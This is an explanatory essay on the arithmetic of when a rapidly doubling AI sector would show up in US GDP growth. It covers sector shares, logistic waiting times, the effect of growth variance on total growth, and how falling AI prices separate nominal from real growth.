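# When a fast-doubling AI sector becomes visible in GDP: the arithmetic of shares

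## What would it mean for AI to be visible in GDP?

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and governments and newspapers usually mean its growth rate when they say "economic growth". The artificial intelligence (AI) sector, a small part of that total, consists of the firms that supply computing power for AI, build the models and sell the services that run on them. By several measures, the sector has more than doubled every year since 2023, while the economy of the United States, home to the sector's largest firms, has grown by a few percent a year. Economists have therefore begun to ask when AI's growth will show up in GDP growth.

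The pace is easiest to see in the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that make up most of the market for the most advanced models. According to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), their combined revenue tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025 and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August. These figures are annualized, which means that the sales of a recent month or quarter are scaled up to a full year. Growth looks less even since August. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $1.4 billion a year earlier, but that its quarter-over-quarter growth fell from about 144 percent to 47 percent. Even 47 percent a quarter, if it lasted, would multiply revenue more than fourfold in a year. OpenAI's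 annualized revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

AI computing has grown at a similar pace. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, where You and Bye work. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy* that US spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025.

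GDP moved far more slowly. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US accounts, put growth after inflation at 2.8 percent for 2024 and, in a revised figure, 2.1 percent for 2025. Korinek and McKelvey offer two explanations for the contrast. Firms take time to adopt a new technology, and the national accounts spread AI across dozens of industry categories and adjust only cautiously for how fast it improves. Both are probably right. But much of the contrast would remain even with perfect measurement, because a very small sector is still small after it doubles.

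### What GDP counts

GDP is the sum of value added over all producers. A producer's value added is its sales minus what it spends on intermediate inputs, the goods and services it uses up in making something else. BEA gives the example of a kayak maker, which buys fiberglass, rubber, aluminum and energy. Suppose it sells $1 million worth of kayaks and spends $600,000 on those inputs. Its value added is $400,000, which covers wages, taxes and profit. Adding up sales instead would count the aluminum twice, once when the kayak maker buys it and again as part of the kayak's price.

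*Gross Product Originating*, an older BEA note, explains that statisticians can reach the same total in other ways, by adding up final spending or the incomes that people and firms earn in production. The method matters for AI because a new data center appears in final spending as investment, while much of what AI companies sell does not appear there separately. Suppose a law firm pays $100 for an AI service and includes the cost in its fee. When a household pays that fee, only the fee counts as final spending, and the AI company's value added is part of it. If the law firm charges what it charged before and takes on no extra work, GDP does not rise, because $100 of value added has moved from the law firm to the AI company and its suppliers. AI revenue can therefore double without any increase in total output.

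Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP removes the effect of price changes, so a year in which only prices rose shows no real growth. In the third quarter of 2026, nominal US GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent and real GDP at 4.3 percent, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Rising prices account for the difference. An annual rate is how much GDP would grow in a year if the quarter's pace continued (BEA 2026). Headline growth figures are nearly always real. This complicates matters for AI, because the price of a given capability falls so fast that a doubling of sales is very different from a doubling of real output.

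### Total growth as a weighted average

Divide the economy into the AI sector and everything else. The increase in total output is the sum of the two increases, and each of these is the size of the part times its growth rate. Dividing through by total output gives

total growth = s × (growth of AI) + (1 − s) × (growth of the rest)

where s is the AI sector's share of total output at current prices. The first term is the sector's contribution to growth, in percentage points. Now suppose that AI makes up 0.5 percent of the economy and doubles within a year, while the rest grows by 2 percent:

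- contribution of AI = 0.5% × 100% = 0.5 percentage points
- total growth = 0.5% + 99.5% × 2% = 2.49%

If AI had grown by 2 percent like everything else, the total would have grown by 2 percent too. The doubling therefore adds 0.49 points of extra growth, which is total growth minus what it would have been if the sector had grown only as fast as the rest. Extra growth and contribution are almost equal in this example, but they can differ widely. A sector that makes up a tenth of the economy and grows by 2 percent, like the rest, contributes 0.2 points but adds no extra growth.

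The sector's share of the economy, s, matters as much as its growth rate. A sector ten times as large, at 5 percent of the economy, would add the same 0.49 points by growing a little under 12 percent, which is fast but not unprecedented. The size of s depends on what one counts as part of the sector.

### Three sizes for one sector

Suppose an AI company sells $100 of services in a year and pays a cloud company $60 for computing. The cloud company expects more demand, so in the same year it spends $150 on new data centers, including $100 on imported chips. The size of AI in this example could be given as $100, $60 or $150, and each figure corresponds to a measure in common use.

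The $100 is the AI company's revenue. Revenue reaches the press soonest, but it only roughly indicates value added, since in this case $60 of it goes to the cloud company and its suppliers. Adding the two companies' sales together counts the computing twice. Revenue also depends on accounting choices. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, reports that when a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can book the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain sales of this kind. For OpenAI, that choice alone makes the difference between an annualized revenue of $50 billion and one of $70 billion. Value added is the same under either method, because booking the full price raises sales and inputs by the same amount.

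Annualizing inflates the figure further when a company is growing fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion, but the growth rates Nolan gives imply that its revenue over the first three quarters of 2026 was about $33 billion. On the other hand, revenue leaves out AI that companies give away.

The $60 is spending on AI computing. Korinek and McKelvey build a national figure for this from the electricity that data centers use. They convert the electricity into hours of chip time and multiply by the hourly rental price of each type of chip. The figure includes computing that no customer pays for directly, such as free chatbots and the training of new models, but leaves out the margin that AI companies earn on top of their computing costs. Korinek and McKelvey assume that training and research take about half of all AI computing, and say the data on this are very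 thin.

The $150 of capital investment enters GDP in the year it is made, whatever the equipment later earns, because investment is final spending. The main investors are large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, according to the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth* (2025), and the investment includes software as well as buildings and machines. While firms are still building, investment can far exceed sales. Anthropic, for example, had $17 billion of revenue in its latest quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

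However, GDP subtracts imports. The $100 of foreign chips adds $100 to both investment and imports, which leaves $50 of domestic production. According to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), AI investment was making a big contribution in the real accounts, but much of the money went to imported goods, so the net effect on GDP was more modest.

If the invented economy produces $10,000, its AI sector starts with a share of 1 percent by revenue, 0.6 percent by computing and 1.5 percent by investment (0.5 percent after subtracting imports). A sector that doubles every year grows from 0.6 to 1.5 percent in about sixteen months, so these differences matter less than they seem to. Mixing the measures is a more serious mistake, because revenue, computing and investment grow at different speeds. A forecast that takes its starting share from one measure and its growth rate from another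 doesn't describe any actual sector.

### Three meanings of "visible"

On the most lenient reading, AI is visible in GDP as soon as an accountant can list its contribution. AI already meets this standard. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that, on the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 percent and spending on software at 9.6 percent, while a surge of imported chips and other AI goods weighed on growth. But this reading has no lower limit, so even a contribution of a hundredth of a point would count. A listed contribution also doesn't prove that the economy would have grown less without AI. Residential investment fell by 3.3 percent in the same quarter, which Rainey attributes to data centers squeezing out home building. If so, the lost home building offset part of what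 AI added to GDP.

A stricter definition of visibility requires total growth to rise by more than a stated amount. One percentage point a year is a convenient benchmark, though it isn't derived from theory. It is large enough to matter, since an economy growing by 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and one growing by 3 percent doubles in about 23. But US growth has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947, by Econbrowser's calculation. Adding one point to the 2.1 percent of 2025 would only match that average, so the headline figure alone would not look unusual.

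On a third reading, therefore, AI is visible only when an observer can tell its effect from ordinary fluctuation. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) plots quarterly growth in the United States, which rose from 0.1 percent at the start of 2025 to 4 percent one quarter later, fell to 0.2 percent by the end of that year and reached 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. With swings that large, an observer could not pick out an extra percentage point of growth in a single quarter. The estimates also get revised. BEA first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4 percent and four weeks later raised it by 0.9 points, nearly the full one-point benchmark. Brown attributes the revision partly to the AI buildout and to software, so it is a good example of a change that an accountant can attribute to AI but that still falls within the normal range.

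The readings can also conflict in other ways. AI might add a full percentage point to GDP growth in a year when a recession subtracts two, which would meet the benchmark without being noticeable in the total. Or strong consumer spending might raise growth for a few quarters while commentators credit the data centers. Much disagreement over whether AI "is in the GDP numbers yet" probably arises because people have different readings in mind.

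### Why people ask

Forecasters have the most obvious reason to care, because an extra percentage point of annual growth for ten years leaves an economy about 10 percent larger than it would have been. That is enough to change most long-range plans for debt, pensions or energy.

AI could also complicate public finance by shrinking the tax base while total output grows. Korinek and McKelvey point out that rich countries raise most of their revenue from income and payroll taxes, and the wages behind those taxes could shrink if AI replaces labor. They argue that a finance ministry making ten-year projections from conventional data will give this risk far too little weight. A government that wanted to tax computing or AI services instead would need to know how large that base is and how fast it is growing, which official statistics do not show. Central banks have a similar problem, because they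 use the national accounts to estimate how much slack the economy has and what interest rate suits it, and Korinek and McKelvey expect AI's effects to appear in those accounts faintly and late.

The remaining reason concerns whether GDP would give warning of a dramatic economic change. If revenue from the most advanced AI kept tripling every year, it would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this extrapolation very naive, but they use it to show that either the growth slows within that time or AI will have dramatically reshaped the economy. Korinek and McKelvey fear that GDP might not give notice of the second outcome. In their account, falling prices now hide most of the growth in what AI can produce, and if AI became a close enough substitute for human labor, those prices could stop falling and the growth could abruptly appear in the headline figures.

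Even without any such break, there would be little warning. As long as a sector is small and doubles every year, its contribution to growth also roughly doubles every year. It would therefore take only two years to go from a quarter of a percentage point, which nobody could pick out of the quarterly figures, to a full point.

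## How many years does a sector that doubles yearly need to move total growth?

While a sector is very small, its contribution to growth roughly doubles each time the sector does. This approximation fails for a larger sector because its share of the economy cannot keep doubling. If AI made up 30 percent of the economy and doubled while everything else grew by 2 percent, its share would rise to about 46 percent, not double to 60. We can derive a rule that holds at every size with a few lines of algebra, using only the starting share and the two growth rates.

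### Odds, shares and years

Call the output of the AI sector A and the output of everything else R, and suppose that each grows at a constant rate, a for AI and b for the rest. The algebra is simplest with continuously compounded rates, which treat growth as building on itself at every moment instead of once a year. A yearly doubling is then a rate of 69.3 percent (the natural logarithm of 2), and ordinary growth of 2 percent a year is a rate of 1.98 percent. After t years, starting from A₀ and R₀,

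A = A₀e^(at) and R = R₀e^(bt)

Dividing A by R gives

A/R = (A₀/R₀)e^((a−b)t)

The ratio of the sector's output to the rest of the economy's, A/R, is the sector's odds. A sector with 20 percent of the economy has odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds grow exponentially at the rate Δ = a − b, the gap between the sector's growth rate and that of the rest of the economy. This continues however large the sector becomes, because the ratio has no upper limit.

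The share equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so it levels off as it approaches 100 percent. Odds of 0.01 correspond to a share of 0.99 percent, odds of 1 to 50 percent, and odds of 100 to 99 percent. For a small sector, the odds and the share are nearly equal, so the doubling shortcut works at first.

To find how fast the share rises at a given moment, compare the sector with the whole economy. If AI grows at the rate a and the total at the rate g, then AI's share grows at the rate a − g. Metcalfe, Foster and Ramlogan (2003), in *Adaptive Economic Growth*, use the same relation for any number of industries: each industry's growth rate equals the average growth rate plus the growth rate of its own share. With two sectors, g = sa + (1−s)b, so a − g works out to (1−s)Δ. AI outgrows the total by less than it outgrows the rest, because AI is itself part of the total. Multiplying by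 s turns the growth rate of the share into a change in the share:

ds/dt = s(1 − s)Δ

The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. While s is small, 1 − s is close to 1, so the share grows almost exponentially. The share rises fastest at one half, where a sector that doubles every year gains almost 17 percentage points of the economy a year. The rise then slows because less of the economy is left to gain. The curve is symmetric, so the climb from 1 percent to 50 takes as long as the climb from 50 to 99.

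Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, found that this curve fit a wide variety of cases of new technologies replacing old ones remarkably well. In a substitution, the new product takes customers from the old one, whereas AI's share of GDP can rise while the rest of the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. On a logarithmic scale, the odds follow a straight line whose slope is the growth gap, so an analyst who plots AI's odds this way would see any slowdown in its growth as a bend in the line.

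The waiting time follows directly. If the odds grow at the rate Δ, the number of years T needed to get from one level to another is

T = ln(target odds ÷ starting odds) ÷ Δ

A sector that starts at 1 percent of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2 percent, reaches half the economy in about 6.8 years. The ratio of its output to the rest's starts at 1/99 and must reach 1, a 99-fold rise. The natural logarithm of 99 is 4.60, and the ratio's logarithm rises each year by the gap between the two log growth rates, 0.693 − 0.020 = 0.673. Dividing 4.60 by 0.673 gives 6.8 years.

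With ordinary annual growth rates, the odds multiply each year by (1+a)/(1+b). For a doubling sector this factor is 2 ÷ 1.02, or 1.96, so the odds almost double. The logarithm of 1.96 is again 0.673, so both versions give the same number of years. They also closely match an example from economic history, in which a modern sector starts at a tenth of the economy and grows at 4 percent a year while a traditional sector grows at 1 percent. The yearly formula gives 75 years until the two are equal, and Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, gives 74.

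With ordinary annual growth rates, extra growth over a year equals the sector's share at the start of the year times a − b. If the sector doubles while the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent, a − b is 98 percentage points. The sector therefore produces one point of extra growth when its share reaches 1/98 of the economy, or 1.02 percent. Total growth of 10 percent requires eight extra points, which means a share of 8.2 percent.

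### Why total growth speeds up when no sector does

In this setup neither sector ever changes its pace, and yet total growth rises every year. Since g = b + sΔ and only s moves, total growth accelerates at Δ times the rate at which the share rises:

dg/dt = s(1 − s)Δ²

The right-hand side is the variance of growth rates across the economy, with each sector weighted by its share. Variance measures spread by averaging the squared distances from the average growth rate. AI grows faster than the average by (1−s)Δ, and the rest of the economy grows more slowly by sΔ. Squaring these gaps, weighting them by share and adding them gives s(1−s)²Δ² + (1−s)s²Δ², which simplifies to s(1−s)Δ².

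The same result holds for any number of sectors, and it comes from biology. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher (not the Fisher of the substitution curve) stated that the average fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to its genetic variance in fitness. Baez (2021), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, gives a short proof for populations of several types, each growing at its own rate. The same proof applies to an economy if "type" is replaced by "sector" and "fitness" by "growth rate". The result is exact when every type's growth rate stays constant. Otherwise, the change in average growth also includes the share-weighted average of the changes in the growth rates.

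For AI, that additional part turns negative as soon as the sector's growth slows. A sector that doubled one year and grew about 52 percent the next would add the same extra growth in both years, because its larger share would offset its slower growth.

By the variance formula, a sector that doubles yearly speeds up total growth by only 0.14 percentage points a year when its share of the economy is 0.3 percent. The acceleration rises to 0.45 points a year at a share of 1 percent, 4 points at 10 percent and 11 points at 50 percent, all in continuously compounded terms. It also depends on the square of the gap in growth rates, so a sector with half the gap accelerates total growth only a quarter as fast at the same share. With a gap of 3 points instead of 67, the acceleration would be about 0.02 points a year even at its peak, too little for people to notice from one year to the next.

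Growth rates always differ between sectors, so the variance is never zero. Metcalfe and colleagues checked this with data on 459 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1996. If all the industries had grown at the same rate, their shares of output in 1958 would have correlated perfectly with their shares in every later year. Instead, the correlation weakened almost every year.

If each industry had grown at a constant rate, the differences between industries would have made total growth rise decade after decade. But US growth has not risen that way. It has averaged 3.1 percent since 1947 and was 2.1 percent in 2025. The fast industries must have slowed down as they grew, or their prices must have fallen and kept their shares small, or both. The formula is correct, but its conditions have rarely held for long, and a forecast for AI has to explain why they would hold this time.

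### The waiting times

Korinek and McKelvey's estimates of what they call AI GDP give a realistic starting share. They treat all American data centers and AI laboratories as an island that imports electricity and human labor, sells AI services to the mainland and trains new models for its own later use. The island's GDP is the value of the services and the training minus the imports. Data center construction does not count, because the island buys the data centers from the mainland. On this definition, AI GDP was $42 billion in 2023, $102 billion in 2024 and $251 billion in 2025, when it was similar in size to the revenue of American passenger airlines. Total US GDP was roughly $28 trillion, $29 trillion and $31 trillion in those years, so the island's share was about 0.15, 0.35 and 0.8 percent.

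The share is smaller for the world as a whole. The research newsletter Exponential View estimates that the generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. You and Bye, who cite this estimate, put it at around a thousandth of the world economy. The estimate counts revenue, not value added. Starting shares between 0.1 and 1 percent therefore cover most of the plausible range.

If the sector doubles every year and the rest grows by 2 percent, the number of years until each milestone is as follows.

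| Starting share | One point of extra growth | Total growth of 10% | Half the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.5 | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| 0.3% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 0.5% | 1.1 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 0.0 | 3.2 | 6.8 |

A sector that starts at 0.3 percent first adds a full percentage point to total growth in the twelve months that begin 1.8 years from now. Those months end 2.8 years from now, and the first official figure for them comes later. Likewise, a sector that starts at 1 percent (the bottom row) adds its first full point over the coming year.

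Korinek and McKelvey's estimate for 2025 is close to that bottom row, but their AI GDP was growing by about 145 percent a year, not 100. At a share of 0.8 percent, another year at that pace would add a little over one point to growth in 2026. Official growth may not come out a point higher, though. Their figures are in current dollars, so they measure growth in spending before adjusting for inflation. More importantly, the calculation assumes that the rest of the economy grows as it would have anyway. If value added merely shifts from AI's customers to the AI sector, as in the law firm example, total growth stays the same even with the AI share and growth rate that Korinek and McKelvey report.

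The path between the milestones is very uneven. These are the yearly figures for a sector that starts at 0.3 percent. The last column compares GDP with what it would have been if AI had grown by only 2 percent a year, like the rest of the economy.

| Years from start | AI share | Total growth over the next year | GDP above the no-gap level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
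| 2 | 1.1% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 4.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 9.9% | 8.4% |
| 6 | 14.6% | 16.3% | 17% |
| 7 | 25.1% | 26.6% | 33% |
| 8 | 39.7% | 40.9% | 65% |
| 9 | 56.3% | 57.2% | 128% |

Economic growth looks almost normal for the first three years. Growth of 3.1 percent is the American average since 1947, and 4.2 percent would look like a good year. After three years of doubling, GDP is only 2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Two years later, growth is close to 10 percent. The sector's share of GDP rises by less than 8 points in the first five years and by 48 points in the next four.

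The bottom rows show the growth rates that follow from expecting another nine years of doubling, but they are not a forecast. Growth of 40 or 50 percent a year is far above anything a large economy has recorded, and the assumption of two constant growth rates would need a strong defense long before that point. Anyone who finds 57 percent growth impossible has to say which assumption fails and roughly when.

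### Starting share and growth rate

The starting odds appear inside a logarithm in the time formula, so an error of a given factor shifts every milestone by the same number of years. If the true starting share is half of what a forecaster believes, the sector needs one more doubling of its odds, and every milestone comes about 1.03 years later. Even a tenfold error shifts the dates by only 3.4 years.

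This is reassuring, because estimates of the starting share depend on rough guesses. Korinek and McKelvey assume that AI companies earn one and a half times what they spend on computing to serve customers. They set the labor cost of AI services at 10 percent of that spending, a first pass based on a loose analogy with consumer internet companies. If such guesses made their total twice as large as it should be, the milestones would come about one year later. Likewise, $200 billion is closer to two thousandths of the world economy than to one, but that difference shifts the milestones by less than a year.

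The growth gap, by contrast, divides the whole expression. If the gap is half as large, the wait for a given share is twice as long, and the error grows with the distance to the milestone. With a starting share of 0.3 percent and the rest growing by 2 percent, the waiting times in years are:

| Yearly growth of the sector | One point of extra growth | Total growth of 10% | Half the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
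| 20% | 18.3 | 34.4 | 35.7 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 1.8 | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| 145% | 1.0 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 200% (tripling) | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.4 |

Slower sector growth delays the one-point milestone because the sector's share rises more slowly and must be larger before the sector adds a point to total growth. A sector that triples every year adds a point when it makes up about 0.5 percent of the economy, while one that grows by 20 percent a year must reach 5.6 percent.

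The 20 percent row matches the low end of the recent growth of mature technology giants, which You and Bye put at 20 to 30 percent a year. They find it natural to expect the leading AI companies to slow toward that range as their markets fill up, but after the growth of 2025 and 2026 they leave open when or whether this will happen. If the whole AI sector had slowed to 20 percent growth while its share of GDP was still 0.3 percent, it would have needed another 18 years to add one percentage point to total growth.

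The current growth rate is uncertain. Korinek and McKelvey use electricity data to estimate that US computing grew by a little over 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025. Their alternative estimate, based on chip sales, is 291 percent for 2024 and 166 percent for 2025, but it covers the whole world, so the two need not agree. A forecaster who started from a share of 0.3 percent and extrapolated the worldwide rate for 2024 would predict that AI will make up half the economy in 4.3 years. Using the 2025 rate would change that to 6.1 years. Neither a single year's growth rate nor an average over two or three years is a safe basis for a forecast that far ahead.

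How fast the rest of the economy grows hardly matters by comparison. If it grows 3 percent a year instead of 2, a doubling sector that starts at 0.3 percent of the economy takes 8.7 years instead of 8.6 to reach half.

In You and Bye's very naive extrapolation, AI revenue triples every year and reaches the size of today's world economy in about six years. The formula also explains this timing, since a sector that starts at a thousandth of the economy and triples yearly reaches half the economy in 6.4 years. The two endpoints are nearly the same, because if the rest of the world economy grows only slowly, a sector as large as today's world economy makes up about half of the new total. You and Bye add that on the same trend the leading AI companies would need a little less than four years to match one ordinary year's growth in the world economy. So more than half of the six years could pass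 before the sector's yearly revenue equaled what the world now adds to its output every year.

The same arithmetic applies over much longer periods. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output since two million B.C. as a sum of exponentials, each representing a way of making a living. In one version, output from hunting doubles every 230,000 years and output from farming every 860. A sector's output must double 6.6 times relative to the rest of the economy to go from 1 percent of the total to half. On Hanson's figures, farming would have needed about 5,700 years for this, while a sector that doubles every year needs less than seven. In both cases, the faster mode exists in small quantities long before it affects total growth. Hanson therefore suggests that, to understand how the current mode of growth differs from the previous one, we look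 for activities that already doubled every 6 to 15 years before the transition. The number of scientific journals, for example, has doubled about every 15 years since about 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

### What the waiting times assume

All of these figures depend on the sector keeping its pace, and growing from 0.3 percent to half the economy takes almost nine doublings in a row. Metcalfe (2003) reports in *Industrial Growth and the Theory of Retardation* that the economists Simon Kuznets and Arthur Burns studied industries in detail in the 1930s and found slowing growth to be a central feature of capitalist development. Hanson likewise writes that processes that grow much faster than the economy almost always slow down as they reach the limits of its size, and that very rarely one speeds up the whole economy instead. The risk of a slowdown matters much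 less for the one-point milestone than for the others. Reaching it from 0.3 percent takes fewer than two further doublings, and a sector that has more than doubled in each of the last few years might well manage two more.

The calculation also assumes that the rest of the economy keeps growing at its own rate, whatever AI does. Solomon and Golo (2014), in *Microeconomic Structure determines Macroeconomic Dynamics. Aoki defeats the Representative Agent*, study what happens without that assumption. In their example, an old sector would shrink by 35 percent a year on its own, and a new one, which starts at a hundredth of the old one's size, would grow by 15 percent. Each also receives a yearly inflow equal to a tenth of the other's size. Total output falls at first because the old sector dominates it, then recovers as the new sector takes over and determines the overall growth rate. They call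 this pattern "crossing exponentials" and report that it fits dozens of real cases. After Poland liberalized its economy, for example, activity more than doubled in some counties and almost halved in the rest of the country.

With the inflows, the old sector eventually grows as fast as the new one and settles at about 16 percent of the economy in the example, instead of shrinking toward nothing. AI could have a similar effect. If it made other industries more productive, they would grow faster than 2 percent. AI's share would then rise more slowly than in the tables, but total growth would be higher, so AI would be visible in GDP sooner than its share alone would suggest. If AI mostly took customers, workers or electricity from other industries, its share would rise a little faster than in the tables, but total growth would be lower. Solomon and Golo's example is an extreme case of this,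 in which total output shrinks while the new sector booms.

Adding the two sectors together also leaves out how buyers use their output. If people need AI alongside other goods and cannot easily replace those goods with it, a large increase in AI output lowers its price, and AI's share of spending can stop rising while its real output keeps doubling.

Prices also complicate the calculation, because the formula needs the share and the growth rates in the same units. The share at current prices follows nominal spending, whereas headline GDP growth is adjusted for price changes. If AI prices move in line with other prices, the nominal and real versions of the calculation agree. When AI prices fall quickly, real output far more than doubles if revenue doubles, and revenue may not change at all if real output doubles. Metcalfe and colleagues avoid the problem by taking prices as given, which is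 reasonable for their purpose but not for a product whose price falls as fast as AI's.

Finally, the milestones refer to actual growth, which the statistics may not fully record. To recognize a milestone in the national accounts, a reader would also have to know what growth would have been without the gap. That baseline is exactly 2 percent in the year-by-year calculation, but nobody observes it in a real economy.

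## Which doubling counts when AI prices are falling?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI GDP grew by about 145 percent in dollars in 2025, which means it doubled about every nine months. But a dollar bought far more AI in 2025 than in 2024. When they count that improvement as extra output, growth comes to about 2,660 percent, a doubling about every two and a half months.

Both the nominal and real doubling times count. AI's nominal growth determines how quickly its share of spending rises, and its contribution to real GDP growth is that share multiplied by its real growth rate.

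### Nominal and real growth gaps

Spending on a product equals its price times the quantity sold. With continuously compounded rates, nominal growth is therefore real growth plus the rate of price change. Writing this out for AI and for the rest of the economy, and subtracting one line from the other, gives

nominal gap = real gap + change in relative price

where the relative price is the price of AI compared with the prices of everything else. If AI gets cheaper relative to other things, the last term is negative, and AI's share rises more slowly than its output would suggest.

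Suppose AI's real output doubles every year, the rest of the economy grows by 2 percent a year, and AI starts at 0.3 percent of the total. The table shows how long AI takes to reach 1 percent. At roughly that share, a sector that doubles every year adds one percentage point to growth if relative prices don't change.

| Yearly change in AI's relative price | AI's nominal growth, if other prices are flat | Years from a 0.3% share to 1% |
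|---|---|---|
| +10% | 120% | 1.6 |
| 0 | 100% | 1.8 |
| −15% | 70% | 2.4 |
| −30% | 40% | 3.8 |
| −40% | 20% | 7.5 |
| −49% | 2% | never |

In the bottom row, the falling price exactly cancels the growth in output. AI would still add a constant 0.2 points or so to real growth each year for as long as the pattern lasted.

The formula for how fast total growth accelerates changes in the same way. With stable relative prices it was s(1−s)Δ². When relative prices move, one of the two gaps is nominal and the other is real:

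acceleration of real growth = s(1 − s) × nominal gap × real gap

So a sector with no nominal gap never speeds up the economy, however fast its real output grows. We can't infer an acceleration in GDP from the capabilities of AI models alone, because it also depends on the nominal gap.

The figures for 2025 show how large the difference can be. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDPA)*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives nominal US GDP as $29,298 billion in 2024 and $30,762 billion in 2025. Without Korinek and McKelvey's AI GDP, the rest of the economy grew by 4.5 percent in current dollars. BEA reports that the prices of what Americans bought rose by 2.6 percent that year. AI's spending rose 2.45-fold and its quantity 27.6-fold, so its price must have fallen by 91 percent. In continuously compounded terms, the identity becomes

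0.85 = 3.30 − 2.45

Falling prices offset almost three quarters of the real gap. The remaining 0.85 still raised AI's share from 0.35 to 0.82 percent in one year. Purchases rose proportionally more than prices fell, which suggests that buyers readily substitute AI for other things, although better products and wider adoption must also have raised demand.

### How to price a unit of AI

All of this depends on the price index. Statisticians can rarely count the quantity of a service directly, so they divide spending by a price index and call the result real output. If the index falls too slowly, measured real output grows too slowly by the same factor.

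Changes in price are hard to separate from changes in quality. BEA's *Estimating Methods* describes the standard solutions, most of which reach GDP through the price indexes of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The traditional method tracks the same product over time, which works for standardized goods but becomes less accurate when products and prices change quickly. For computers, BLS prices the improved parts separately, using information from manufacturers and price-comparison websites. For many other products, it uses hedonic adjustment, in which a regression estimates how much each characteristic adds to the price so that statisticians can remove the effect of improvements.

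Quality adjustment of this kind has long had a large effect on measured computer prices. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) reports that the quality-adjusted consumer price of computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. That is the fall in the price of a machine with the characteristics of a 2005 computer, which few people would have wanted by 2018, and not in what shoppers actually paid. It works out at about 10 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey write that statistical agencies treat even quality-adjusted declines of 20 to 30 percent a year as outliers.

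Korinek and McKelvey's own price index for AI falls by 94 percent a year. It uses data that Demirer and colleagues collected from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Sellers charge per token, a unit of text about the size of a word fragment. For each tier of performance on benchmarks, which are standardized tests, the data give the weekly price of the cheapest model. Korinek and McKelvey link the monthly price changes into one index. A new top tier enters only in the month after its introduction, so its arrival doesn't distort the index. The price per token at a given level of performance fell by about 97 percent a year. But the length of models' answers to benchmark questions grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year, so customers needed more tokens for the same job. Adjusting for this gives the 94 percent decline, which means that a dollar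 buys about 16 times as much AI each year.

That index covers inference, or running a finished model to serve users. For training new models, they use Ho and colleagues' finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year.

Both adjustments start from an estimate of raw computing, which Korinek and McKelvey derive from data centers' electricity use. They measure it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia. American AI computing rose from 1.1 million H100 equivalents in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. Spending grew more slowly, from $37 billion to $219 billion, because newer chips do more work per dollar. For 2025, Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply the following changes.

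| What one counts | Spending multiplied by | Quantity multiplied by | Implied change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | 2.4 | 3.1 | −23% |
| Training of new models | 2.4 | 8.9 | −73% |
| Inference | 2.4 | 39 | −94% |
| AI GDP | 2.4 | 28 | −91% |

The spending column hardly varies, because Korinek and McKelvey assume that computing is split evenly between training and inference every year. The assumption has little effect on nominal AI GDP, which would be about 6 percent higher in 2025 if inference took two thirds of computing instead of half. Real growth is more sensitive to the split, because the price of inference falls much faster than the price of training.

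A further weakness is that Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from what computing costs but take the price index from what AI companies charge. This works only if the companies' profit margins stay about the same. If companies cut their margins to win customers, part of the measured fall in price reflects smaller margins, and dividing spending on computing by that price overstates the growth in output.

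### What a benchmark gain is worth

Even a perfect index of benchmark performance would not measure how much that performance is worth. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness uncertain. Users may choose an overpowered model for a simple task, or use AI for tasks with only marginal benefits. Conversable Economist argues more generally that extra speed and power may be valuable up to some point and worth much less beyond it. For example, someone who wants help with a short email gains little from a model that can also solve research problems in physics.

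The objection has limits, because many customers pay more for a stronger model when a cheaper one is available, so the extra performance must be worth something to them. Spending has also grown while prices collapsed, which would be odd if users already had all the AI they could use. But some customers' willingness to pay for the best model doesn't show that everyone values a 16-fold increase in benchmark-adjusted output as 16 times the output. The index counts ten answers from a cheap model as ten times the output of one answer from an equally good model, even if nobody has a use for the other nine.

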